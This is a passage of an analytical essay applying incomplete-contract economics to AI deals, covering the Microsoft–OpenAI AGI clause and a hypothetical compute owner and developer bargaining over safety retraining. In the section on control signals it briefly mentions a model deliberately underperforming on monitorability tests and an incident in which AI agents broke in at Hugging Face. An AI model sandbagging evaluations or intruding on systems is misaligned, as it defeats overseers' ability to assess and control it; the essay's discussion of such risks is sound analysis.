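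A binding decision by a specialist, which lawyers call expert determination, works best when the question is clear. An engineer asked whether a data centre can deliver 200 megawatts knows what to measure, but a panel asked whether a system is AGI first has to decide what counts as AGI, and that decision settles most of the dispute. The companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's, made it clear that they did not share a definition. The companies later confirmed that their contract contained one, but it may have been the Charter's wording, the profit test or something else. Unless that definition was much more precise than the published versions, whoever chose the panel's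 members would have had a large influence on the result.

The same agreement also included a more workable term. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits based on computing power. Engineers can measure the computation that goes into a model, so the companies could apply those limits without agreeing on whether the model counted as AGI.

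### Replacing AGI with a date

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the statement concerned which products had to run on Microsoft's cloud, and it did not fix any defect in the AGI clause. It seems to have been meant to reassure people that the Amazon deal had not affected Microsoft's rights.

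The reassurance held until 27 April, two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would also stop paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI. The amendment solved the problem of open-ended payments, because both sides could now calculate the end date without a panel.

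Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Field concluded the same in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. They are very probably right about the most important terms. But the announcement did not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, so AGI might still affect when those rights end.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The panel might have had its first case a few months later. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman, by then its president, said that people might look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as the moment when AGI was created. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported that Brockman shared Huang's claim and wrote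 that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Under the October 2025 terms he could not have left open which model it was, because OpenAI's payments would have stopped when the panel verified a particular declaration.

The panel would have begun with conflicting scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and human testers solve nearly all of them. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard setup let Astra keep notes of its choosing, while the other also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The standard setup is meant to allow fair comparisons between different companies' models. A panel deciding Microsoft's rights would not need such comparisons, so it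 could reasonably have preferred the higher score. Even the higher score would not have settled whether Astra was AGI, since ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said that a perfect result would not prove AGI because the test's puzzles are much more closed than the real world.

The Charter's definition concerns paid work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits it into two requirements: the system must be able to do many kinds of work, and it must do them without constant direction. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These don't look like the scores of a system that outperforms humans at most work, but the panel would have needed human scores on the same tasks for comparison. It would also have had to decide whether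 "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether to count physical work.

Outside experts had already voiced the disagreements the panel was likely to have. Two analysts at Forrester, a research firm, classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of how it learns, collaborates and builds tools, although they accepted that its collaboration was unreliable and that it needed close supervision. The AGI Society thought the published evidence was insufficient. It distinguished abilities Astra lacked from abilities nobody had tested. In a contract, that distinction would raise the question of which party loses when a test is missing. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry's claims, said Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his definition. A panel of Forrester analysts and a panel chaired by Marcus could have read the same evidence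 and sent the revenue to different companies. The profit test would not have helped, because it would have turned the argument into one about OpenAI's future earnings.

### Was the trigger unworkable, or did the parties sell it?

The episode has two possible explanations. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the clause was neither concrete nor easily observable. It raises the question, for example, of whether anyone could measure a system's performance at most work before it was in use, or when legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. The dispute over Astra supports this view, and so does the clause's history. The parties added a sum of money, then a panel, then fixed dates, and each change made the contract depend less on the meaning of AGI.

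But the parties never tried to apply the clause, so its failure as a test for AGI cannot fully explain why they removed it. The Information had reported in December 2024 that both companies were considering removing it as part of OpenAI's conversion. By April 2026 each had more to gain from removing it. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and Microsoft got payments that would continue even if OpenAI built AGI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion, which Microsoft could hope to collect under any definition of AGI. One analyst she quotes thought the amendment would ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking customers in, and another saw Microsoft reducing its exposure to OpenAI. OpenAI described the amendment in terms of certainty and predictability.

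The second explanation fits the timing better, although the clause's vagueness is part of the reason the parties wanted to trade it. A vague trigger is tolerable while the event seems remote, but much less so when billions of dollars a year depend on an unpredictable answer that could come at any time. Microsoft's reported fears suggest that a party can also threaten to invoke such a trigger even if it is too vague to show whether AGI has been reached. The parties could agree on what ending the dispute was worth without agreeing on what AGI meant.

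They could do this because the clause was about money. A fixed date is a good substitute for AGI in deciding how long OpenAI should share its revenue, but it would work poorly in the contract between Fellgate and Orrin, where the danger starts when Orrin trains a model without the new property, whatever date the contract sets. By then, the companies had also removed the indirect protection in the 2019 licence. Microsoft's rights had covered models developed after AGI since October 2025, and the companies had replaced the original exclusion with guardrails they did not publicly define.

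## Does economic theory say that an indescribable requirement defeats a contract?

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to describe a future AI system in a contract, and seven years later they replaced the description with dates and sums of money. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that firms in that position often do not need a description. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they generally lose nothing by being unable to describe the physical events that will produce those payoffs. This result is sometimes called the irrelevance theorem.

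If the theorem applied to Fellgate and Orrin, they could have written an adequate contract in January 2027 without any idea which property researchers would discover in 2029. They would have needed to know roughly how likely such a problem was, and what fixing it would cost and save each of them. Maskin cautions that the parties would do only as well as they would have if they could describe everything, which may still be badly. A perfect description would not have helped if a court could not verify the relevant facts.

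### Contracts that mention only payoffs

Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties care about future events only because of what they will gain or lose from them. The parties can therefore number their future actions from 1 to m without knowing what they are, and the contract specifies the payoffs they want in each case. When the actions become known, the parties match them to the numbers. This works a little like a financial market, where people buy claims that pay out in different circumstances and decide later how to spend the money.

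A contract can give a seller reason to deliver the right good without describing that good in advance. Suppose a seller will supply one unit of a good, which will be worth v to the buyer if it is the right good and nothing if it is not. Nobody knows at signing what the right good will be. The contract says that the seller will later describe a good and that the buyer may take it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. As long as the two can't renegotiate, the seller has a strong incentive to offer the right good.

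This case is easy because both sides know v in advance. Usually the buyer's value and the seller's cost will depend on what happens, and each party will want to misreport its own figure. Maskin and Tirole show that a suitable procedure can make truthful reporting in each party's interest, but only under certain conditions. Both parties must learn the true state of affairs by the time they use the procedure, and a court must be able to check whether a proposed action is feasible. The parties must also either commit not to renegotiate or be risk-averse.

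The remaining condition, welfare-neutrality, matters a great deal for safety. It requires the contract to treat two situations alike whenever the parties' preferences in them are the same. Maskin and Tirole illustrate why it matters with a worker who makes a widget. Hard work makes a high-quality widget more likely. It also makes the widget blue, while shirking makes it red, but nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay for blue, and the worker bears no risk. Otherwise, the payment has to depend on quality, so a hard-working but unlucky worker loses money.

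The parties can report values and costs later because a procedure can offer them choices that reveal this information. For example, someone who values a good highly will pay more for it. But nobody's choices depend on the colour, so no offer would reveal it. Evidence of this kind therefore has to be in the contract from the start.

### Buying a tool that nobody can describe

Maskin's own procedure is easiest to follow with an example. The figures and the AI setting are illustrations; his model has an unnamed buyer and seller. Suppose Orrin wants a small company, the toolmaker, to develop a monitoring tool for whatever safety problem matters most in two years' time. The toolmaker spends e₁ on research, which makes the tool more valuable to Orrin. Orrin spends e₂ on adapting its software, which makes the tool cheaper to build. In millions of dollars, the tool's value v and its building cost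 c are

v = 10 + 4√e₁

c = 6 − 2√e₂.

The toolmaker should spend on research until another dollar adds only a dollar of value, which happens at e₁ = 4. By the same reasoning, Orrin should spend 1. The tool is then worth 18 and costs 4 to build. Subtracting the 5 that the companies invested leaves a surplus of 9 for them to share.

Without a contract, they would invest first and bargain afterwards. Suppose they split the gains from trade, v − c, equally. The toolmaker pays for all of its research but keeps only half of the value it adds, so it stops at e₁ = 1. Orrin stops at 0.25. The tool is now worth 14 and costs 5 to build, and the surplus falls to 7.75. Economists call this hold-up. Once a company has sunk money into a project, its partner can use that investment to extract better terms, and a company that expects this invests less. It would be hold-up, for example, if SpaceX threatened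 to use its 90-day exit unless Anthropic paid more.

Fixing the price in advance would make things worse in this example. The toolmaker's research benefits only Orrin, and Orrin's preparation benefits only the toolmaker, so with a fixed price neither would invest, and the surplus would be 4.

Maskin's solution is to let the price depend on what the parties report after they have invested. Orrin announces what the tool is worth to it, the toolmaker announces what the tool costs to build, and

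price = announced value + announced cost − 9.5.

If both are honest, the price is 12.5 and each company gains 4.5 after paying for its investment. The toolmaker now keeps the full return on its research because an extra dollar of value raises the price by a dollar. Likewise, Orrin keeps every dollar it saves in building costs. Each therefore invests the efficient amount.

Orrin would like to announce a lower value, because claiming 12 would reduce the price to 6.5. But the toolmaker can challenge the claim. Orrin then has to pay the toolmaker a fine, say 10, and choose between no trade and buying the tool for 15. A company that valued the tool at 12 would not pay 15 for it. Orrin values it at 18, so it would rather buy and gain 3, which shows that its claim was false. If Orrin refuses to buy, the challenge fails and the toolmaker pays a fine of 20.

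Orrin can challenge the toolmaker's announcement in the same way. If the toolmaker claimed that the tool cost 6 to build, Orrin could make it choose between building the tool for 5 and not trading. The toolmaker would agree to the lower price only if the true cost was lower than it had claimed.

The table shows what each company gains in the main cases, leaving out the investments it has already made.

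| What happens | Orrin | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin announces 18 and the toolmaker accepts | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Orrin announces 12 and the toolmaker accepts | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Orrin announces 12, the toolmaker challenges, Orrin buys at 15 | −7 | 21 |
| Orrin announces 12, the toolmaker challenges, Orrin refuses to buy | −10 | −10 |
| Orrin announces 18, the toolmaker challenges, Orrin refuses to buy at 20 | −10 | −10 |

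The toolmaker gains from a challenge only if Orrin has lied, and otherwise loses. Orrin knows this and tells the truth, so nobody ever pays a fine. An arbitrator only has to establish what the companies announced and chose, and whether the toolmaker delivered the right tool, without ever working out what the tool is worth.

In the last row, an honest Orrin that faces a false challenge still loses its fine of 10. Maskin can accept this because a rational toolmaker would never make a false challenge, but a real company might want more reassurance.

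Maskin doesn't claim that anyone uses contracts like this, though he thinks auctions and options often follow much the same logic. Maskin and Tirole make the procedure less laborious by adding an opening round in which one party proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. If both can predict how the full procedure would end, they settle at once and have to describe only the action they agree on.

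### Why the parties would rather keep the fine

For the procedure to work, the contract has to send the toolmaker's fine of 20 to a third party, such as a charity, rather than to Orrin. Suppose Orrin has lied and the toolmaker has challenged it. Orrin gains 3 by buying at 15. If it could collect the fine by refusing to buy, it would refuse, and a justified challenge would fail.

But just before the money goes to the charity, both companies would prefer to keep it. They can agree to change the contract and split the 20 between them. They would also bargain over the sale, since neither gains from wasting a valuable tool. Orrin paid a fine of 10 at the start and now gets 10 back, and the two companies split the 14 of gains from trade. Each ends up with 7, the same as if they had no contract. Orrin prefers this to the 5.5 it would get by telling the truth, so it lies. The toolmaker expects to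 keep only half of the value it adds, so it cuts its research.

In *Complexity and Renegotiation*, Segal (1999) models parties who cannot rule out renegotiation and will find only one of n possible goods worth trading. As n grows, the outcome of any long-term contract, however ingeniously it uses the parties' announcements, approaches what they would get by waiting to contract until they know which good they want. Hart and Moore (1999) answered Maskin and Tirole with another model in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*. Maskin accepts that in both models a procedure like his leaves the parties no better off than having no contract at all. For economists who find these models convincing, the important question becomes who owns the assets and makes the decisions later.

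The more goods are possible, the more of them the parties can use as threats. If the contract lets the toolmaker choose the design, the toolmaker can offer a cheap imitation and wait for Orrin to pay extra for the real thing. If Orrin may choose, it can demand an absurdly elaborate version and charge for dropping the demand. The contract could rule out the bad designs by name if there were only three possible designs, but not if there were thousands that nobody can describe yet. AI safety seems closer to the second case, since researchers could discover many properties over five years.

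Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) gives a simpler example that is close to a contract for safety research. A research unit tries to produce an innovation worth V to a customer, and neither side can describe the innovation in advance. If the contract cannot be renegotiated, the customer can promise any share of V, and being unable to describe the innovation does no harm. If the innovation is worth $100 million and the customer has promised $80 million, the customer will pay because the alternative is to go without it.

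If the parties can renegotiate and would split the gains equally, the promise is worth less. The customer can falsely claim that the innovation is useless, reject it, and then bargain the price down to $50 million. Tirole shows that when both sides have limited funds, more elaborate contracts can give the researchers any share up to half, but no more. A company that promised a very large reward for an unspecified safety breakthrough would therefore struggle to be believed, because the researchers would know that it could refuse to recognise the breakthrough and pay them much less.

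Maskin and Tirole think that rational parties could commit not to renegotiate. They note that irrevocable trusts already exist, and suggest that parties could register their contract publicly and carry out its procedure in front of an arbitrator. The contract could also void any second agreement and entitle whichever party revealed it to a large penalty from the other, so that neither would trust the other enough to make one. Maskin and Tirole credit Hart with noticing that the parties could sometimes undo their contract anyway by trading through a middleman, and they concede that renegotiation is pervasive in practice.

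A ban on renegotiation seems especially unattractive for AI contracts. The parties in the theorem have foreseen their possible payoffs, so they know what they are giving up when they make a contract irrevocable. But companies that fear they have overlooked something important would want to be able to amend their contract. In 2019, for instance, Microsoft and OpenAI would have struggled to predict the commercial situations that later led them to change their agreement.

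### Replacing the fine with a coin toss

Maskin's other answer allows renegotiation but relies on risk aversion. When a challenge fails, the toolmaker bets with Orrin on a coin toss, paying or receiving an amount g, instead of paying a fixed fine. Both parties break even on average. As long as Orrin is neutral about risk, the toss therefore gives it no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The toss still punishes the toolmaker because the toolmaker dislikes risk.

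For example, suppose the toolmaker's utility from a payoff of x million dollars is −e^(−x/10), a standard way to represent a fixed degree of risk aversion. Tossing a coin to win or lose $27 million is then about as bad for the toolmaker as losing $20 million for certain. Maskin would have a computer carry out the toss as soon as Orrin refuses to buy, so the two have no time to renegotiate.

The companies might cancel the toss before Orrin decides. If the toolmaker has challenged falsely, both know the toss is coming, and the toolmaker would pay to avoid it. If they split the benefit of cancelling equally, the toolmaker would pay only 10. For the toolmaker to lose 20 after such a deal, the stake has to rise from 27 to about 47. If the challenge is justified, the toolmaker would refuse to cancel the toss, because cancelling could give Orrin a reason to make the challenge fail.

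The possibility of bargaining also changes the price the toolmaker should offer in its challenge. Orrin knows that if it refuses to buy, the companies will bargain and it will get half of 14, or 7. It would therefore refuse to pay 15, which would leave it with only 3. But the toolmaker can offer the tool at 10. This offer still exposes the lie, because a company that values the tool at 18 gains more by accepting than by bargaining (8 rather than 7), while a company that values it at 12 gains less (2 rather than 4).

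Maskin concludes that Segal's and Hart and Moore's results depend critically on the assumption that the parties are risk-neutral. Two other replies question how the renegotiation would work. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, argue that Hart and Moore implicitly assume one party can extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. Without that assumption, a simple contract giving the buyer an option is enough, even in very complex environments. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because a company that demanded an absurdly elaborate tool might not want to pay for it if the toolmaker agreed to make it.

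Evans (2002), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, models renegotiation as bargaining that can go on indefinitely. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has a non-expiring option to trade on those terms. An efficient result is generally possible because the bargaining can end in several ways, and the parties can use the prospect of a worse ending to discourage underinvestment. This result is weaker than Maskin's because the parties could reach a good outcome but could also settle into a bad one.

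Economic theory therefore does not imply that an indescribable requirement must defeat a contract. Indescribability can do serious damage when combined with renegotiation, and economists disagree about how much that damage depends on how the parties bargain and on their attitudes to risk.

### When people try these procedures

All of this assumes that people are good at predicting each other's reasoning. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, using the Moore and Repullo procedure that inspired Maskin's. In one setting the buyers and sellers knew exactly what the good was worth, and in another they were slightly uncertain. The procedure failed to produce honest announcements in a substantial number of cases even when everyone knew the value exactly, which is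 the setting most favourable to the theory. Uncertainty about the value therefore cannot explain those failures.

Lying can make sense for a buyer who doubts that the seller will challenge. With the figures in the table, Orrin would do better by announcing 12 if it thought the toolmaker was more than about 68% likely not to challenge. The obvious remedy is to raise the fines, which would make lying less tempting.

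Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found a problem with large fines. In their experiments, people retaliated against those who had used arbitration legitimately. In the table, Orrin can retaliate against a justified challenge by refusing to buy, which costs Orrin 3 and the toolmaker 31. If the contract raised Orrin's fine to 100 and the toolmaker's to 200, refusing would still cost Orrin only 3 but would cost the toolmaker 211. A toolmaker that expected Orrin to retaliate might let it lie.

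Executives advised by lawyers may be less willing than laboratory subjects to lose money for revenge, but they might still punish one challenge to discourage the next. The results also don't rule out every such procedure, because Fehr and colleagues designed a new one that achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency once they included people's tendency to return favours and injuries in the theory. A contract of this type would need testing on people before anyone relied on it for safety.

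### What would AI companies have to foresee?

None of these economists was writing about AI safety, so how well their conditions fit it is a matter of judgment. The central condition is that the parties can put probabilities on their own payoffs, which Maskin admits may well be too much to expect.

AI companies' forecasts can be far off. Anthropic, for example, grew much faster in early 2026 than it had planned. This does not refute the assumption, because the theorem requires the parties to assign probabilities, not to predict accurately. If Anthropic had given such rapid growth a 2% chance, it would have met the condition. Maskin and Tirole also assume that both parties assign the same probabilities, although they suspect that the theorem would hold without this assumption.

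A crude forecast about safety also seems possible. In January 2027, Fellgate and Orrin might agree that researchers had a 30% chance of discovering a property serious enough to justify retraining a model. They might expect retraining to cost Orrin between $500 million and $2 billion in lost sales, and an unsafe model to cost the two companies more than that in lawsuits and lost customers. Insurers make rough estimates of this sort, and neither company would need to know what the property was to make them.

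They could then adapt Maskin's procedure. Suppose that in 2029 Orrin says retraining would cost it $1.5 billion and asks Fellgate to contribute on that basis. Fellgate suspects the real cost is $900 million. It could make Orrin choose between leaving the model as it is and retraining it for a payment of $1.2 billion. If Orrin chose to retrain, it would reveal that it had exaggerated the cost.

Fellgate, however, has to know roughly what retraining costs before it can risk a challenge. The toolmaker in the earlier example knew that the tool was worth 18 to Orrin, but Fellgate doesn't see Orrin's sales forecasts. Maskin and Tirole thought that their result would probably extend to cases in which one side learns more than the other after signing. Later work confirmed this, provided that the parties start with the same information. If one side already knows more at signing, indescribability can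 matter, and Orrin surely knows more about its own research at that point than Fellgate does.

The companies may never learn what the new property was worth. A buyer finds out how useful a tool is by using it, but the main benefit of a safety property is preventing disasters. If Orrin retrains its model and no accident follows, the companies still won't know whether retraining prevented one. They could only compare estimates, and even a small amount of uncertainty violates the conditions Maskin assumes.

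The coin toss also suits a large company poorly. The toolmaker would dread a toss for $27 million, but Orrin might hardly notice it. If Orrin were a hundred times as tolerant of risk as the toolmaker, the toss would have to be for about $200 million to replace a guaranteed fine of $20 million. The banks that finance data centres would probably object to such a term. Courts in England and the United States are also reluctant to enforce payments meant to punish one party rather than compensate the other, so a very large fine might fail for legal reasons before anyone could renegotiate it.

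Even if the companies solved all these problems, welfare-neutrality would remain. Suppose there are two possible versions of 2029, one in which the new property greatly reduces the risk to the public and one in which the researchers were mistaken and it makes no difference. Retraining costs Orrin the same in both, and any harm would fall entirely on people outside the contract. A contract that protected the public would require retraining only in the first version. But Orrin's and Fellgate's payoffs are identical in the two, so, as with the colour of the widget, neither company's choices would show which version it was in. The procedure could begin to tell them apart only if something outside it, such as legal liability or an insurer's premium, made the companies pay for at least part of the harm.

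## Who should have the right to decide when the contract is silent?

When researchers describe the new property in 2029, Fellgate and Orrin's contract has no term on whether Orrin may keep training a model that lacks it, but somebody will still decide. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else. They more or less define ownership as having the residual control rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells so well that the publisher wants more. If the contract has no term for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

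Fellgate owns the data centre, but this may not give it the right to decide about Orrin's training, because it has leased out the capacity until the end of 2031. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, note that a company with the right to run a government-owned prison for several years has residual control during those years. By the same reasoning, Orrin controls the chips, except where the contract gives some control back to Fellgate. An ordinary take-or-pay contract therefore probably leaves the decision about the new property to the developer.

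### How ownership changes a bargain

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) explains the theory with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many potential impurities to list in a contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine can charge a lot to switch to low-ash coal because the plant would have to bring other coal a long way. A plant that expects this may locate halfway between several mines and accept higher transport costs. Or it can buy the mine at the start, so that it can order the manager to dig low-ash coal and replace her if she refuses.

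Buying the mine also weakens its manager's incentive to look for improvements, because she now needs the plant's permission to make them and the plant can demand part of the gain. The plant might promise to interfere only when necessary, but Grossman and Hart argue that it cannot commit to this. Residual rights are by definition powers that the parties could not specify in advance, so they could not have specified when the plant should use them either. Fellgate would have the same difficulty if it promised to stop Orrin only over real dangers.

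Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership more narrowly, as the power to exclude other people from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree. An equal split gives him 80, which is less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer to agree, because the skipper is easy to replace. He then gets 120, so he learns. A compute owner with a veto over its tenant's work could discourage investment in the same way. Orrin's engineers would have less reason to develop a safety method for Fellgate's machines if Fellgate could demand a third of the benefit for allowing them to use the method.

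In both models, once the parties know what the contract left out, they bargain their way to the decision that is best for them jointly. Ownership affects who pays and what they invest beforehand, but not that decision. This is discouraging for safety. Suppose retraining would cost Orrin $1.5 billion, while keeping the model exposes Orrin to $300 million in expected lawsuits and Fellgate to $100 million. The public would bear the rest of the harm. If Orrin has the right to decide, it keeps the model. If Fellgate has the right, Orrin can pay it anything between $100 million and $1.2 billion for permission and still keep the model. Giving Fellgate the right protects the public only if something prevents that payment or Fellgate would refuse it.

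Hart has doubts about the theory's foundations. Fully rational parties could use Maskin and Tirole's procedures, or write a contract that let only the power plant make offers, and would then need ownership less. He knows of no real case of such procedures and not many of such contracts. He concludes that people are not fully rational. That reasonably explains why ownership matters in practice, but it leaves economists without an agreed model of how it matters.

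### Saving money on what the contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny apply the theory to a government's choice between running a prison and hiring a company to run it. Contracts with private prisons cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail. According to Hart, the contracts are much less complete about guards' use of force and the quality of staff, so a company can hire cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract.

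In the model, a manager spends effort e finding ways to cut costs. This saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), a loss that is observable but not verifiable. The efficient effort maximises c(e) − b(e) − e. A private contractor keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so it maximises c(e) − e.

Suppose that c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = 3√e. (These figures are an illustration; in the paper, each extra unit of effort does at least as much damage to quality as the one before.) The net benefit of the cuts is √e, and more effort is worthwhile until

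1 / (2√e) = 1,

which gives e = 0.25 and a net gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The contractor instead continues until

2 / √e = 1,

which gives e = 4. It saves 8 at a cost of 4 and is pleased with the result. But quality has fallen by 6, so the net result is a loss of 2.

Renegotiation does not help here. Once the contractor has found the cuts, they save 8 and do 6 of damage, so the parties would agree to keep them. The effort of looking for them has already been wasted. Hart and colleagues assume that a cut always saves at least as much as the damage it does, but they acknowledge that some cuts, such as failing to train guards, might do more damage than they save. Some cuts to AI safety work could easily do the same, and the companies would have no reason to reverse them if the damage fell on other people.

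If the government runs the prison, the manager needs permission for each cut and has to take quality into account. But he receives at most half of the net gain, so he makes too little effort. His effort is 0.0625, and the gain is about 0.19. Public managers may also put too little effort into improving quality. Suppose that effort i on improvements is worth 4√i. A contractor has to persuade the government to pay for an improvement and receives half of its value. A public manager also receives half if nobody else could carry out his ideas, but less if the government could replace him and keep most of the benefit. The last row of the table assumes that the government could keep three-quarters of the benefit.

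| Who controls the prison | Net gain from cost cuts | Net gain from improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Private contractor | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Government, with an irreplaceable manager | 0.19 | 3 | 3.19 |
| Government, with an easily replaced manager | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Hart and colleagues find the case for public control strongest when cost cutting does a lot of damage and public employees are not much worse than private ones at improving quality, or when there is little to improve. They think the case is strong for maximum-security prisons and weak for rubbish collection. Shleifer, writing separately, emphasises that competition, reputation and non-profit providers all strengthen the case for private provision. Competition works best where customers can judge quality. Orrin's customers would soon notice if its model became slow or unhelpful,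 but they would not notice that it lacked a property nobody had tested for.

The safety work that nobody can check against the contract is the most like the quality of prison guards. Orrin will presumably maintain its g-mean² score because it promised to. But it can still save money by having one person investigate the monitor's alarms instead of ten, by hiring less experienced people, or by continuing a training run when an odd result deserves a week of investigation. It can also stop looking for kinds of failure that have no name yet, which is the work most likely to have found the new property before 2029.

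The comparison with public prisons fails in an important way because Hart and colleagues assume a government that cares about everyone its decisions affect, while Fellgate is a company. Like Orrin, Fellgate would not count the full loss of quality, even if it had control.

### Control that moves when something happens

The right to decide can pass from one party to the other during the contract. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled an entrepreneur with no money who needs an investor. The investor cares only about profit, while the entrepreneur also enjoys running the company. One of them will later have to make a decision, such as whether to close a failing business. As Vauhkonen (2003) explains in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, the contract between the entrepreneur and the investor cannot depend on that decision or on the project's true quality, but it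 can depend on a verifiable signal of quality, such as short-term profits. It may then be best for the entrepreneur to keep control after a good signal and for the investor to take over after a bad one.

Venture capitalists use terms like this. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of contracts with technology start-ups, under which an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a set level, even if the entrepreneur had broken no promise. Such a term would suit Fellgate and Orrin, because in 2029 Orrin has kept all of its promises.

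A signal that only moves the decision to someone else also doesn't need to be as accurate as one that ends the contract. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a serious hidden problem, and a test flags 80% of those and clears 90% of the sound ones. It will flag 8 bad models and 9 sound ones. If every flag ended the contract, more than half of the terminations would be mistaken. Someone with the right to examine flagged models and decide could instead let the 9 sound ones continue.

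An AI contract could use several signals in place of earnings to decide when control moves. One is a fall in a monitorability score, but the developer usually runs the tests, and a model might deliberately underperform on them. An incident, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, is easier to prove but comes after some of the harm. Engineers can measure training compute, but using it as the signal would move control for every large model, dangerous or not. For Orrin, the best signal might be a public warning from a scientific panel, named in the contract, that a newly discovered property matters for models like Orrin's. The parties could agree to this in 2027 without knowing what the property will be. However, Orrin would then have an incentive to lobby the panel, and a competitor might lobby it too.

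Vauhkonen adds an intermediate stage to the model, in which the two parties share control. If they disagree, a neutral third party can have the deciding vote, as outside directors sometimes do on a start-up's board. For instance, a lower monitorability score could lead to shared control, and an incident could lead to a complete transfer.

Aghion and Bolton's model fits AI safety less well in two ways. First, the entrepreneur has too little money to pay the investor to use its control differently, whereas a large developer could afford to. Second, the model's contract is the best one for the two people who sign it, so outsiders' interests don't count. This problem is clearest in an earlier version, which Bolton (2014) describes in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*. In that version the two disagree about risky investments, and the entrepreneur, who is more optimistic,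 keeps control where they disagree most. Developers and outsiders may well disagree most about the most capable models, which outsiders would least want to leave to the developer. Bolton also admits that this line of theory has so far given practitioners little operational guidance.

### The developer, the compute owner or an independent body

Orrin knows the most about its model. It sees training results first and can run more tests whenever it likes. It also gains the most from wrongly continuing, because it avoids falling behind and paying for retraining. If it fails to act and the model causes harm, it could face lawsuits and lose customers, but it would bear only part of the damage. The argument for leaving the right with Orrin is that its staff will work harder on new ideas, including safety ideas, if they do not need anyone's permission to use them.

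Fellgate can see how many chips are running and how much power they draw, but this tells it very little about whether a model is safe. Giving it more control would not automatically change this. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership alone does not make new facts observable, because an outside company can contract for the same audits as an owner, though they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. Fellgate would therefore need to negotiate a right to inspect Orrin's work as well as a right to stop it. It could misuse the right to stop by demanding money or giving the chips to a higher-paying tenant. But if it does nothing about a dangerous model, it continues to collect $2 billion a year and probably suffers less from an accident than Orrin would. An ordinary compute owner therefore seems more likely to act too rarely than too often.

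That changes if the owner competes with its tenant, as Google does with Anthropic, and as SpaceX did when Musk claimed the right to reclaim its chips. Suppose Fellgate also sells AI models, and a six-month halt at Orrin would bring it $1.5 billion in extra profit. If Orrin has to pay its usual $1 billion during the halt, Fellgate gains $1.5 billion from a false alarm. If the contract suspends the fee, Fellgate still gains $500 million. Any inspection would also show Orrin's methods to a rival. A competitor has engineers who can understand the evidence, which an ordinary landlord may not. But the competitor might keep quiet about a missing safety property if its own models lacked it too.

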